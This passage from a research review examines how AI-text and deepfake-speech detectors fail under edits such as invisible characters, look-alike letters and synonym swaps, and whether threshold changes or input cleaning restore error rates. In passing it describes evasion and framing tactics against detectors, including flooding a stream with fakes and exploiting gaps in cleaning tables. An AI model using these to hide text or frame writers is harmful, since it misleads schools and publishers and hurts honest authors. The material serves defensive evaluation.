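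| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | TPR | FPR after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 21% → 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 23% → 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 74% → 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 41% → 22% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 69% → 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 24% → 0% | 0% |
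| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 23% → 0% | 0% |

On DetectRL, log-likelihood and log-rank flagged every one of the 1,440 altered human documents, Lastde 68% and Binoculars 31%.

A log-likelihood detector treats low average surprise per token as a sign of AI writing, even when a person wrote the text. A language model normally receives a common word as a single token, but invisible characters break the word into many. In *NormDetect*, a study of the same edits, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) found that AI documents with zero-width spaces averaged 506 tokens, compared with 279 after the characters were removed. Many of the added tokens are the same invisible character. After a few repetitions, the language model can probably predict the next one almost perfectly, so the average surprise falls sharply.

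Shill and Nandi found that this edit raises the average score of human text by 2.3 and that of AI text by 1.4. The gap between the averages shrinks from 1 to 1 + 1.4 − 2.3 = 0.1. Human text moves further because it starts further from the score where both classes nearly meet. The inserted characters largely determine the score after the edit, so the detector gives almost every document the same verdict.

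Whether zero-width spaces hide AI text from Binoculars depends on how strict the threshold is. Cui and colleagues measured an average ratio of 0.85 for AI text with zero-width spaces. This is below the 0.869 threshold that Shill and Nandi obtained for an FPR of 1%, so at that threshold Binoculars flags most of the altered AI text, but it also wrongly flags 62% of the altered human text. Cui and colleagues used a stricter threshold of about 0.80, for an FPR of 0.1%. At that threshold, Binoculars caught 2.0% of the altered AI documents, down from 75.5% of unaltered ones.

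A strict threshold doesn't fully protect human writers either. Cui and colleagues made the same edit to 1,000 human documents and reported that the upper 95% confidence bound on Binoculars' false positive rate exceeded 1%. For the bound to be that high, Binoculars must have flagged at least five of the documents, five times the target number.

Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's likelihood with an expected likelihood. Invisible characters that make the text easier to predict raise both, which may cancel much of the effect. The remaining effect depends on the scoring model. On RAID, the detector flagged 2% of the altered human-written documents with GPT-Neo, but 99.9% with the pair of Falcon models that its reference implementation uses by default.

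This result is weak evidence for Shill and Nandi's inference that stronger detectors make more false accusations, because it rests on one comparison of scoring models. The Falcon version does have the higher AUROC on clean text (0.854 against 0.828), but log-likelihood with GPT-Neo flagged 98% of the altered human documents even though its clean AUROC is lower than either version's.

Trained classifiers fail in the opposite direction. The RoBERTa classifier learned from ordinary answers, and text broken into fragments doesn't resemble anything it learned to label as AI-made. It scores nearly every altered AI document below nearly every clean human one, and it catches no altered AI documents. It also caught no AI documents after Shill and Nandi added extra ordinary spaces between words, although Binoculars still caught 62%.

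RADAR's one-sided AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.96 while its TPR falls from 24% to zero. The altered AI documents score higher than most clean human documents, but none reaches the threshold.

### Look-alike letters

Replacing Latin letters with near-identical Cyrillic or Greek ones also breaks words into unusual tokens, but it doesn't add a repeated character that makes the text predictable. Cui and colleagues found that the swap raises the average Binoculars ratio of AI text to 0.93, which is too high to be flagged at either threshold. Binoculars accordingly detected 4.2% of the altered AI documents in their test and 16% in Shill and Nandi's, where it also flagged almost none of the altered human documents.

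With other detectors, look-alike letters cause many false positives. Lastde flagged 71% of the altered human documents on RAID. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 70% with the small GPT-2 model, 13% with the larger GPT-2 XL and 1% with GPT-Neo. All three versions use the same formula, so predicting which error will rise requires testing the exact scoring model in use as well as knowing the formula.

Look-alike letters made AI text harder to detect in Kazakh as well. Ozaman replaced 10% of the eligible Cyrillic letters in AI passages with Latin ones and kept the thresholds set for a 1% FPR. The share of passages detected fell from 99.0% to 63.3% for a classifier based on mDeBERTa, from 99.3% to 27.1% for one based on XLM-R, and from 49.1% to 12.5% for Binoculars.

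### Synonyms

RAID's synonym edit replaces about a fifth of the words in a document. By an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the result is closer to the original than DIPPER's paraphrases are (0.92 against 0.87). It pushes nearly all scores towards "human":

| Detector | Shift, AI text | Shift, human text | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | −0.74 | −0.30 | 74% → 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | −1.01 | −0.68 | 69% → 22% |
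| Lastde | −0.78 | −0.38 | 41% → 9% |
| Log-likelihood | −0.93 | −0.77 | 21% → 9% |
| RADAR | −0.09 | +0.01 | 24% → 16% |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.05 | 23% → 17% |

Because language models tend to produce likely words, replacing one with a synonym usually makes the text less predictable. Human writing already contains many unlikely words, so it has less predictability to lose. Shill and Nandi write that the scores of AI text move about twice as far as those of human text, but this holds only for Binoculars and Lastde. For log-likelihood, the ratio is 1.2.

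Replacing words with synonyms barely shifts the trained classifiers' scores, because the classifiers rely on word choice and style rather than token probabilities, and most of the style remains. Their true positive rates, which were already low, still fall by about a quarter to a third.

After synonym substitution, at most 0.3% of human documents exceed the threshold for the probability-based detectors, fewer than before the edit. The edit therefore helps someone hide AI text but does not help make human writing look AI-generated. It also hides AI text at a stricter threshold. In Cui and colleagues' test at an FPR of 0.1%, Binoculars caught only 14.5% of AI documents edited this way, although the test had only about 50 documents for each edit.

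The log-likelihood results come close to the common shift described earlier, in which the ranking is preserved but the fixed threshold no longer works. With synonyms in both classes, log-likelihood's AUROC on RAID is 0.73, not significantly below the clean value of 0.75, yet the TPR more than halves. The pattern is even clearer with DetectRL's own word-level edit, where the two-sided AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.91 on clean text, but the TPR at the old threshold falls from 42% to zero. The FPR also falls to zero, so the detector no longer flags any text. Shill and Nandi did not compute a detection cost, but the stable AUROC suggests that minDCF changed little.

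### When a failure counts as an improvement

Pairing nine detectors with eleven edits on RAID and seven on DetectRL gives 162 cases. The one-sided AUROC rose after the edit in 39 of them, and the rise was statistically significant in 31. When the human text was edited the same way, the one-sided AUROC did not rise significantly in any case. The two-sided AUROC was significantly lower than on clean text in 39 of the 99 cases on RAID and 54 of the 63 on DetectRL.

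The log-likelihood detector loses nearly all ability to tell AI text from human text when zero-width spaces are added to both. If a tester adds them only to the AI text, the AUROC rises from 0.75 to almost 1 and the TPR from 21% to 95%, so the tester might wrongly conclude that the edit makes AI text easy to catch.

Edits that change the wording can give misleading results in the same way. On DetectRL, translating text into another language and back raised RADAR's one-sided AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. However, its two-sided AUROC was 0.55, and it flagged 37% of the back-translated human documents. Binoculars flagged none of those human documents, but its TPR fell from 73% to 9%.

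Shill and Nandi conclude that the one-sided gains are not real, which is true if human texts undergo the same edits. If only cheats inserted zero-width spaces, a score that jumps when those spaces appear would be a good way to catch them, and the one-sided AUROC would be the right measure. A two-sided test can also make a detector look better than it is. For log-likelihood and DetectRL's word-level edit, the one-sided AUROC is 0.42, so AI texts edited to avoid detection tend to rank below unedited human texts. The two-sided AUROC is stable, but it doesn't measure how well the detector works for an operator whose human writers don't make such edits.

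The disagreement comes down to how many human texts carry the edit. If a share $w$ of them does, the overall FPR is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = (1-w)\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{clean}} + w\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{altered}}.$$

If 1% of human texts contain dense zero-width spaces, the log-likelihood detector's overall false positive rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2%, double the rate when no texts are altered.

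Many researchers still alter only the AI text. In *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied six methods of making text sound more human, but only to AI text. In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that applies 36 types of attack, including zero-width spaces and look-alike letters, only to AI text.

*IdeaLens* reports that, at a threshold set for a 1% FPR, the commercial detector Pangram 4 caught 99.6% of 496 AI texts with zero-width spaces and another detector, EditLens, caught 91.3%. These detectors may be robust, but a high TPR alone doesn't establish that, since log-likelihood caught 95% of such texts in Shill and Nandi's test. Judging robustness also requires the FPR on human texts with the same characters, which *IdeaLens* does not report.

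### How realistic is altered human text?

Invisible characters can enter a document when a writer copies from a web page or uses certain formatting. A pasted quotation may add a few, whereas RAID's edit puts them throughout the text, so the 98% and 100% figures describe an extreme case. Shill and Nandi did not measure how the FPR rises with the number of characters, and that measurement would be more useful to a school or publisher. Software can also strip these characters before scoring.

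British spelling, misspellings, missing articles, altered numbers, changed capitals, extra spaces and extra paragraph breaks never raised any detector's FPR on RAID's human-written text above about 2%. Apart from paraphrasing, only the two character tricks caused large numbers of false positives.

Better evidence on realistic changes comes from a company that edits academic English. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with the versions that professional editors returned. The company's rules allowed software only for catching mechanical errors. In the median document, the added and deleted text together came to 17.5% of the original's length. The researchers rescaled the scores of 13 detectors to run from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 throughout. For the 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate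 ChatGPT, five of the detectors gave these false-positive rates:

| Detector | FPR, original | FPR, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+, a variant of Lastde | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Classifier trained on MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |

Professional editing makes Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more human writing, and makes the two trained classifiers, MAGE and RADAR, flag less. Another table in the paper gives changes that differ by up to four points, but their directions are the same for all four detectors. The researchers suggest that editors make a text more predictable, which detectors based on token statistics use as a sign of AI. The MAGE classifier's scores fell furthest for the most heavily edited manuscripts.

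These changes of a few points are far smaller than those from dense invisible characters, but they affect honest writers who made ordinary edits. The study's threshold of 0.5 is a weakness because several detectors already flagged most of the original manuscripts at that threshold. The changes might be smaller or larger at a threshold set for a 1% FPR. The study also includes no edited AI text, so its results don't show whether editing narrows the gap between human and AI text.

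False positives rise further when a language model does the editing. On DetectRL, polishing human documents with a model raised the FPR to 14% for Binoculars, 13% for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo and 9% for RADAR. Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite both human and AI texts, then applied detectors without retraining them. Their own detector, which looks for unusual patterns of similarity between sentences, had an FPR of 1.6% in their standard test. On the rewritten human texts, its FPR was 88% after paraphrasing, 84% after edits meant to make the text sound more human, and 50% after back-translation.

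Their result also shows why a single accuracy figure can be misleading. The detector was still 90.6% accurate on the paraphrased texts, but the reported error rates imply that only about 9% of the test texts were human, so flagging every text as AI-generated would have been about as accurate. Most of the false-positive rates in this test are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that there were only about 51 human texts. The 88% false-positive rate is therefore imprecise, but chance cannot explain a rise of that size.

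Whether these count as false positives depends partly on policy. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four language models rewrite 1,800 human texts. At thresholds set for a 1% FPR, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 30.8% of the rewritten texts and Binoculars flagged 15.1%. Shill and Nandi would count these as false accusations, since a person wrote the originals. Perrone and Romano count them as correct detections and the remaining 69% and 85% as misses. A university that bans all use of AI would agree with Perrone and Romano, but one that permits AI for improving the language would not. Human texts altered by invisible characters or professional human editors are false positives under either policy if flagged, because people wrote every word.

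AI rewriting has also made human text look less suspicious to detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment where AI-assisted rewording of 91 English essays by non-native speakers cut the average FPR of seven detectors from 61.3% to 11.6%. Those detectors and language models are now old, but the result is a reason to measure the effect of AI rewriting separately for each detector.

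Someone might also alter a person's text to frame them for using AI. In an earlier study, *Are AI-Generated Text Detectors Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes to words and letters that would reverse a detector's classification. On a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, they found it harder to make human text look AI-made than to make AI text look human. But zero-width spaces require no search and leave the visible wording unchanged, so someone with access to the file before it reached a vulnerable detector could easily frame the writer.

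Anyone who inspected the file could find the characters but might draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector that gives reasons for its verdicts. In one example, its output lists look-alike letters as a strong sign that a model is trying to avoid detection, and the paper also argues that such letters indicate intent. But the letters are equally consistent with someone trying to frame the writer, or with no intent at all. Ozaman found Latin look-alikes in 5.2% of Kazakh passages that people had published before ChatGPT existed.

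## Can moving the threshold restore the intended error rates?

When a perturbation shifts a detector's scores, moving the threshold can restore the intended error rates, depending on which scores moved. In the earlier worked example, genuine scores average −2, AI-made scores average 2, and the threshold is 0.16. If a processing step lowers every score by 1.5, the operator can restore the original FPR of 1.5% and FNR of 3.3% by lowering the threshold by the same amount, to −1.34.

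Suppose instead that only the AI-made scores fall by 1.5. A threshold of −1.34 again restores the FNR of 3.3%, but the genuine scores are where they always were, so

$$\mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \Phi(-1.34 + 2) \approx 25\%.$$

With the ASVspoof 5 weights, this repair gives a detection cost of 0.52, compared with 0.40 if the threshold is left unchanged. A threshold of −0.49 minimizes the detection cost, but it gives an FPR of about 7% and an FNR of 16%, both well above the original rates.

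No other threshold does better on both errors. Let $z(p)$ be the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share $p$ of a normal distribution in the tail. When both classes have a standard deviation of 1, every threshold satisfies

$$z(\mathrm{FPR}) + z(\mathrm{FNR}) = \mu_{\mathrm{AI}} - \mu_{\mathrm{genuine}}.$$

Moving the threshold cannot restore both original error rates. They require the threshold to be 2.16 standard deviations from one class average and 1.84 from the other, so the averages must be 4 standard deviations apart. They were that far apart before the attack, but are only 2.5 apart after it, and moving the threshold closer to one average moves it further from the other without changing the distance between them.

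Edits to real text fall between these two cases. When Shill and Nandi replaced words with synonyms in both human and AI text, the gap between the two classes' average scores shrank to 84% of its original size for log-likelihood and to 56% for Binoculars. The two-sided AUROC of Binoculars fell from 0.85 to 0.80, so a new threshold could not fully restore its performance. For log-likelihood, a new threshold could probably recover most of the lost performance. But this assumes that human writers make the same substitutions. If only the AI text contains them, log-likelihood's AUROC is 0.51, and no threshold makes the detector useful.

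Moving a single threshold cannot correct even a common shift if the shift affects only some of the traffic. If half of a bank's calls go through the processing step that lowers scores by 1.5, a threshold of −1.34 restores the intended error rates for those calls but flags 25% of the genuine callers in the other half.

### Moving the threshold without labels

An operator who notices a shift rarely has labelled examples of it. Zhou and Wang therefore tested seven corrections that need no labels from the new recordings. They applied each to the detector whose old threshold had failed badly on In-the-Wild. For most, they also applied the same correction to the original ASVspoof 2019 scores and computed a new EER threshold from the corrected scores.

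| Correction | What it does | EER | FPR | FNR | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| Standardisation | Subtracts the mean of the new scores and divides by their standard deviation | 11.2% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| Temperature and shift | Fits a new scale and zero point to the highest and lowest scores | 11.2% | 47.3% | 1.5% | 24.4% |
| Mean alignment | Moves the average of the detector's internal features to its old value | 11.2% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 46.7% |
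| CORAL | Also matches how the features vary together | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| Cohort normalisation, new recordings | Rescales each score using the scores of similar new recordings | 60.2% | 77.5% | 43.9% | 60.7% |
| Cohort normalisation, old genuine recordings | Does the same with genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019 | 12.1% | 76.1% | 1.2% | 38.6% |
| Batch-norm adaptation | Re-estimates the averages that the network uses to normalise its features | 11.2% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 39.3% |

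Standardisation and mean alignment make things worse because they align the averages of whole collections, which depend on how many fakes each contains. About 90% of the ASVspoof 2019 recordings were spoofed, compared with 37% of In-the-Wild. In the normal example, the average score is 1.6 when 90% of items are AI-made and −0.52 when 37% are. An operator who mistakes this difference for a shift in scores will lower the threshold by 2.12, to −1.96, and flag 48% of genuine items, although the detector was working well.

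The temperature and shift correction labels the quarter of recordings with the most suspicious scores as spoofed and the quarter with the least suspicious scores as genuine, then fits a logistic curve to these guessed labels. Since the two groups' scores don't overlap, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, and the boundary can fall anywhere between them. This does little harm on In-the-Wild because the true boundary between the classes also lies in that range. The average error drops by 15 percentage points, although the detector still rejects nearly half of genuine speech.

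On ASVspoof 2021 DF, 96% of the recordings were spoofed, so both quarters were almost all fakes. The corrected detector accepted every recording, which gave an average error of 50%, compared with 17.1% without correction. When Zhou and Wang ran the fit to convergence, the average error was 17.4%, still no improvement. The correction works only if the classes are roughly balanced, and an operator without labels may not know whether they are.

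Cohort normalisation comes from speaker verification, where the comparison recordings are all impostors. Here, the recordings most similar to a fake are mostly other fakes. Subtracting their average score removes the difference the detector needs, and the resulting EER of 60.2% is worse than guessing. Using only old genuine recordings avoids this problem but barely helps, because nearly every new recording then gets the same adjustment.

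CORAL reduced the average error on ASVspoof 2021 DF from 17.1% to 15.5% but increased it on In-the-Wild. None of the three corrections that Zhou and Wang report for both collections helped on both. They tested only one detector, so the sizes of these effects may differ for other detectors, but the dependence on the share of fakes will probably hold.

Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, tried to re-estimate a threshold from a stream of incoming recordings. Their detector learns only from genuine speech and scores a recording by its distance from that speech. The simplest rule flags the top 1% of the stream. A more robust rule uses the median $m$ and the median distance from it, $d$, which a few extreme scores hardly affect:

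$$\tau_{\mathrm{new}} = m_{\mathrm{stream}} + (\tau_{\mathrm{old}} - m_{\mathrm{old}})\,\frac{d_{\mathrm{stream}}}{d_{\mathrm{old}}}.$$

On new ASVspoof 2019 recordings, the share of fakes that each rule caught depended heavily on how common fakes were:

| Fakes in the stream | TPR, top 1% of the stream | TPR, median rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 62.3% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
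| 25% | 3.6% | 34.9% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 4.7% |

When 5% of the stream is fake, the top 1% of scores come almost entirely from fakes, so the threshold is set too high and most fakes fall below it. An attacker could exploit either rule by flooding the system with obvious fakes before sending the ones meant to get through, though the median rule would take much longer to fail.

On ASVspoof 2021 DF, the detector had an FPR of 20.2% at the old threshold and caught 74.8% of the fakes. The new thresholds brought the FPR back to about 1%, but the detector then caught only about 1.5% of the fakes, barely better than flagging recordings at random. A threshold set with labelled genuine recordings from the new collection did no better. After the shift, this detector's highest scores barely separated fakes from genuine recordings, so moving the threshold only traded false positives for missed fakes.

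### Calibrating on attacked samples

An operator who expects an attack can attack their own samples and set the threshold on the results. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) does this for images. Its system tries to reproduce an image with each of a set of known generators and certifies the image as authentic if none can reproduce it faithfully. If one can, the system abstains, because someone could have made the image with that generator.

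Each image gets an authenticity score $a(x)$ for each generator, which is high when the reproduction is poor, so here a high score points to a genuine image. The *safety threshold* is the 99th percentile of the scores of images that the generator made. To get the stricter *security threshold*, the researchers first alter each of these images to raise its score as far as they can, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255:

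$$\tau_{\mathrm{security}} = Q_{0.99}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} a(x_i + \delta)\Big),$$

where $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over the generated images $x_i$. For the generator SD3 Medium, the attack raised the threshold from 0.0365 to 0.038.

The security threshold limits the FNR. At most about 1% of generated images should receive a certificate, provided that they come from the known generators and that attackers do no better than the calibration attack. Sampling error weakens this limit because the calibration set contains 200 images from each of five generators, and the 99th percentile of 200 scores depends on the highest two or three.

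Moving the threshold makes the system abstain on more genuine images. Hashmi and colleagues scored 3,000 images from Reddit using SD3 Medium and applied the safety thresholds of five generators to the scores. The threshold for a 2022 generator left 1,116 images certifiable, while those for newer generators left between 55 and 79. Moving from SD3 Medium's safety threshold to 0.038 to protect against the attack reduced the number from 61 to 55 (0.038 is also another generator's safety threshold). The origin of the Reddit images is unknown, so these counts do not give the share of authentic images that the system certifies. They do suggest that protecting against the attack excludes far fewer additional images than protecting against better generators does.

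The small rise in the threshold could mean that the score is hard to manipulate, or that the attack was weak. The attack uses an approximation of the reproduction process, so a better approximation might raise scores further. In a separate test, the researchers attacked the highest-scoring of 100 generated images and raised its score only from 0.0148 to 0.0154, but they used a single prompt.

The limit no longer holds against an attack that the calibration did not include. Strong random noise gave generated images a score of 0.0366, just above the safety threshold, although the security threshold still stopped them. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that splicing images together, taking screenshots or editing with another model could push scores higher. A defender can recalibrate for each new attack, but cannot list every edit or combination of edits. Attackers can also alter an authentic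 image so that the system abstains on it, and no threshold for generated images prevents this.

All of this evidence comes from images, apart from a small study of video frames that ignored the soundtrack. The method may transfer poorly to detectors of speech and text, because it is practical only if attacks barely move the scores. Attacks with the same limit of 8 steps reduced the accuracy of all twenty ordinary image detectors in the study to below 2%. If an attack can make fakes score as more genuine than most genuine items, a threshold strict enough to stop it will reject or abstain on most genuine items, even when nobody is attacking. In the one-sided example, where the effect is milder, an operator who prepares for the attack by using a threshold of −1.34 flags 25% of genuine items even when there is no attack.

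### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An operator who knows which items a shift affects can set a separate threshold for each group. A bank that can tell which calls went through the processing step could use −1.34 for those calls and 0.16 for the rest, restoring both error rates in both groups.

Text length is an especially convenient basis for groups because anyone can read it off the text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, compared a single threshold, set for an FPR of 5% at 200 tokens, with a separate threshold for each length. For Binoculars they found:

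| Tokens | FPR, single threshold | FPR, separate thresholds | TPR, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 5.0% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |

The middle column averages 300 random splits of the data, and individual splits varied by almost two points either way. The high FPRs for the single threshold contrast with the stable results that Shill and Nandi got for Binoculars on texts of 50 words or more, but they used different texts and a stricter target.

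Because short texts contain little evidence, Janga and Zhan add a rule that returns "insufficient evidence" at any length where the detector probably cannot reach a minimum TPR. With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors they tested abstained at every length. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars returned verdicts, and only at 200 tokens.

Thresholds of this kind guarantee that the detector will flag, on average, at most the chosen share of human texts, provided that new human texts are *exchangeable* with the calibration texts, as they would be if both were random draws from the same source. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) also uses this guarantee for text detectors. A perturbation that the calibration texts lack breaks the condition, as does a change in the mix of sources. At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan set a log-likelihood threshold for an FPR of 5% on pooled texts, and it flagged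 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from AG News.

More elaborate groups are harder to identify. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes FairOPT, which learns a threshold for each of 60 groups. The groups combine three lengths, five personality traits, two levels of formality and two kinds of sentiment. FairOPT adjusts each threshold to improve accuracy within its group until the differences between groups are small enough or the thresholds stop changing.

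FairOPT reduced the average gap between the highest and lowest group FPRs from 95 percentage points, at a threshold of 0.5, to 43 points, which is still very large. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 63.8% to 63.4%. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from giving groups different thresholds. In a version with 15 groups, every learned threshold lies between 0.969 and 0.999, but Jung and colleagues compare FairOPT only with single thresholds of 0.5 and 0.287. A single threshold of 0.98 would also have lowered the FPR in every group and perhaps closed much of the gap.

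FairOPT uses software to estimate a writer's personality, formality and sentiment from the text, so a wrong estimate leads to the wrong threshold. An edit could also move a text into a group with a more lenient threshold, for example by making it longer or less formal, but the researchers did not test any attacks. To set thresholds for perturbed items, an operator would have to group them by how someone altered them. Operators can often identify phone calls from their metadata, but attackers do not disclose their alterations.

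### When two measures count the same text differently

Sometimes no threshold can satisfy everyone because people disagree about which verdicts are errors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three AI versions of each: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished using the full article as well, and one written new from the article alone. They then scored the originals and the AI versions with two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. The table gives results for the 2023–2025 abstracts, and "polished" there means the version made from the abstract alone.

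| Measure | Detector | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals flagged | Pangram | 15.8% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Originals flagged | GPTZero | 10.1% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| AI versions missed | Pangram | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| AI versions missed | GPTZero | 37.6% | 38.4% | 38.6% |
| Polished abstracts flagged | Pangram | 85.1% | 80.1% | 79.8% |
| Polished abstracts flagged | GPTZero | 49.4% | 48.5% | 48.2% |

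None of these thresholds keeps all three measures low. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes little because few texts score in that range. But even a perfect detector would fail this test. The polished abstracts make up a third of the AI versions, so one that goes unflagged raises the share of AI versions missed, and one that gets flagged raises the share of polished abstracts flagged. If $f$ is the share of polished abstracts that the detector flags, then

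$$\mathrm{FNR} \ge \frac{1-f}{3}.$$

A threshold that flagged only 5% of the polished abstracts would therefore miss at least 32% of the AI versions. Karr and colleagues recognise that the same texts have opposite labels under the two measures, and warn against combining the measures as if they were ordinary error rates.

The flags on recent originals are also ambiguous, since some of these texts may have been written with AI. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013–2015. Pangram flagged 25% of recent originals in political science and theology but none of the 152 older ones in those fields, so undisclosed AI use probably explains much of the increase. The paper also finds that texts with more long and academic words get higher scores, but that alone would not explain why the older abstracts were not flagged.

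The default threshold of 0.5 works well for clear-cut cases, at least with Pangram. On the 2013–2015 abstracts, Pangram flagged no originals and missed 2.6% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article, while GPTZero missed 15.7%. But after a commercial "humanizer" reworded the AI versions, each detector missed at least 96% of them. Pangram's average score on the recent reworded versions fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, far below any threshold in the table.

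Researchers still disagree about whether flagging lightly edited human text is an error. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) treats a flag on minimally polished human writing as a false positive. On this view, a person who wrote the content and had software tidy the wording is still the author, and accusing them of cheating would be unjust. After "extremely minor" polishing by the language model Llama 2, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of human texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Perrone and Romano, by contrast, count flags on AI rewrites of human texts as correct.

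A detector's score can at best show whether a model affected the wording, not whose work the text is. Karr and colleagues went beyond proofreading and asked for text that sounded "better and more human-like". A university that allows AI for grammar might well forbid such edits, so the 80% rate at which Pangram flagged the polished abstracts is not a reliable estimate of how often it would flag permitted edits.

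Some researchers want to replace the yes-or-no verdict. *MixDetect* (2026) argues that for edited text the task is to measure how much a model changed, and it lists several detectors, including GPTZero, that have a third class for edited or mixed text. Pangram's developer advertises four classes, from fully human to fully AI-generated, but a single cut-off at 0.5 gives only two.

A second threshold on the same score would separate edited from generated text only if edited text reliably scored between human and generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), which compared 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones, gives a reason to doubt that it does. Editing mainly changed lexical density, the share of words that carry content, which did relatively little to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. An edited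 text may therefore differ from human writing in ways that a score designed to recognise generated text barely measures.

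## Can a detector's scores be kept from moving?

An operator can try to prevent scores from shifting instead of moving the threshold afterwards. The operator can clean each item before scoring it, train the detector on perturbed examples, or change how the detector computes the score. Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and estimate how often a given change will reverse its verdict. Researchers report large gains from such defences, but many altered only the AI-made items, used attacks that weren't designed to overcome the defence, or refitted the threshold to the test data. Each of these choices can make a defence look better than it would be in use.

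### Cleaning the input

Software can undo the insertion of invisible characters and look-alike letters without changing the wording. Shill and Nandi tested a routine that deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike letters using a table of 47 characters, and applies a standard Unicode conversion (NFKC) that turns unusual forms of a character into the plain one. They cleaned altered versions of both human-written and AI-generated documents and kept their old thresholds, set for a 1% false positive rate.

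The routine perfectly restored 97% of the documents containing zero-width spaces. Log-likelihood's FPR on the human-written documents in this group fell from 98.5% to 1.0%, and all nine detectors caught as many AI documents as before the edit. For documents with look-alike letters, detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its clean level, depending on the detector. Removing extra ordinary spaces takes another step, which collapses each run of spaces into one. This step brought detection back to at least 90% of its clean level, but one of the nine detectors then flagged more unaltered human text.

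A larger table of look-alikes did more harm than the short one. Unicode's list, which has 1,861 entries for ordinary keyboard characters, removed 98.0% of the substituted letters, compared with 61.8% for the short table. But detection recovered no better, and four of the nine detectors flagged more unaltered human text. The list maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike capital I is restored as a lower-case L. It changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table. An operator could offset the extra false positives by setting the threshold on cleaned text, but the text would still contain the wrong letters.

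The right table also depends on the language. A table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would corrupt ordinary Russian or Kazakh text, where the Latin letters are the ones that don't belong.

Cleaning can't undo synonym swaps, because the text doesn't show which words were replaced. When an edit combines look-alike letters with new words, as one in DetectRL does, cleaning restores detection to only 16–91% of its level on unedited text. An attacker who knows the table can also pick a character that it omits. RAID's edit wasn't designed to get past cleaning, but it sometimes uses a Cyrillic capital I that the short table lacks. Shill and Nandi did not test an attacker who looks for such gaps.

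Cleaning the training data is a different matter. *DeBERTa-ConPara* compares all four combinations of cleaned and uncleaned text in training and in use, on RAID's hidden test set:

| Training text | Text in use | TPR at 1% FPR, all AI texts | TPR at 1% FPR, unaltered AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Cleaned | Uncleaned | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Uncleaned | Uncleaned | 93.8% | 97.2% |
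| Uncleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

RAID's training data contain each text in twelve versions. Cleaning makes the versions with look-alike letters, zero-width spaces and extra spaces identical to the original, so the researchers' software discards them as duplicates. In one sample, this removed 35.4% of the rows. A detector trained on the remaining rows gets no examples of words broken up by strange characters. When scoring uncleaned text, it catches 11.05% of AI texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on uncleaned text raises these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. If the text is also cleaned before scoring, both rates rise to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered AI text.

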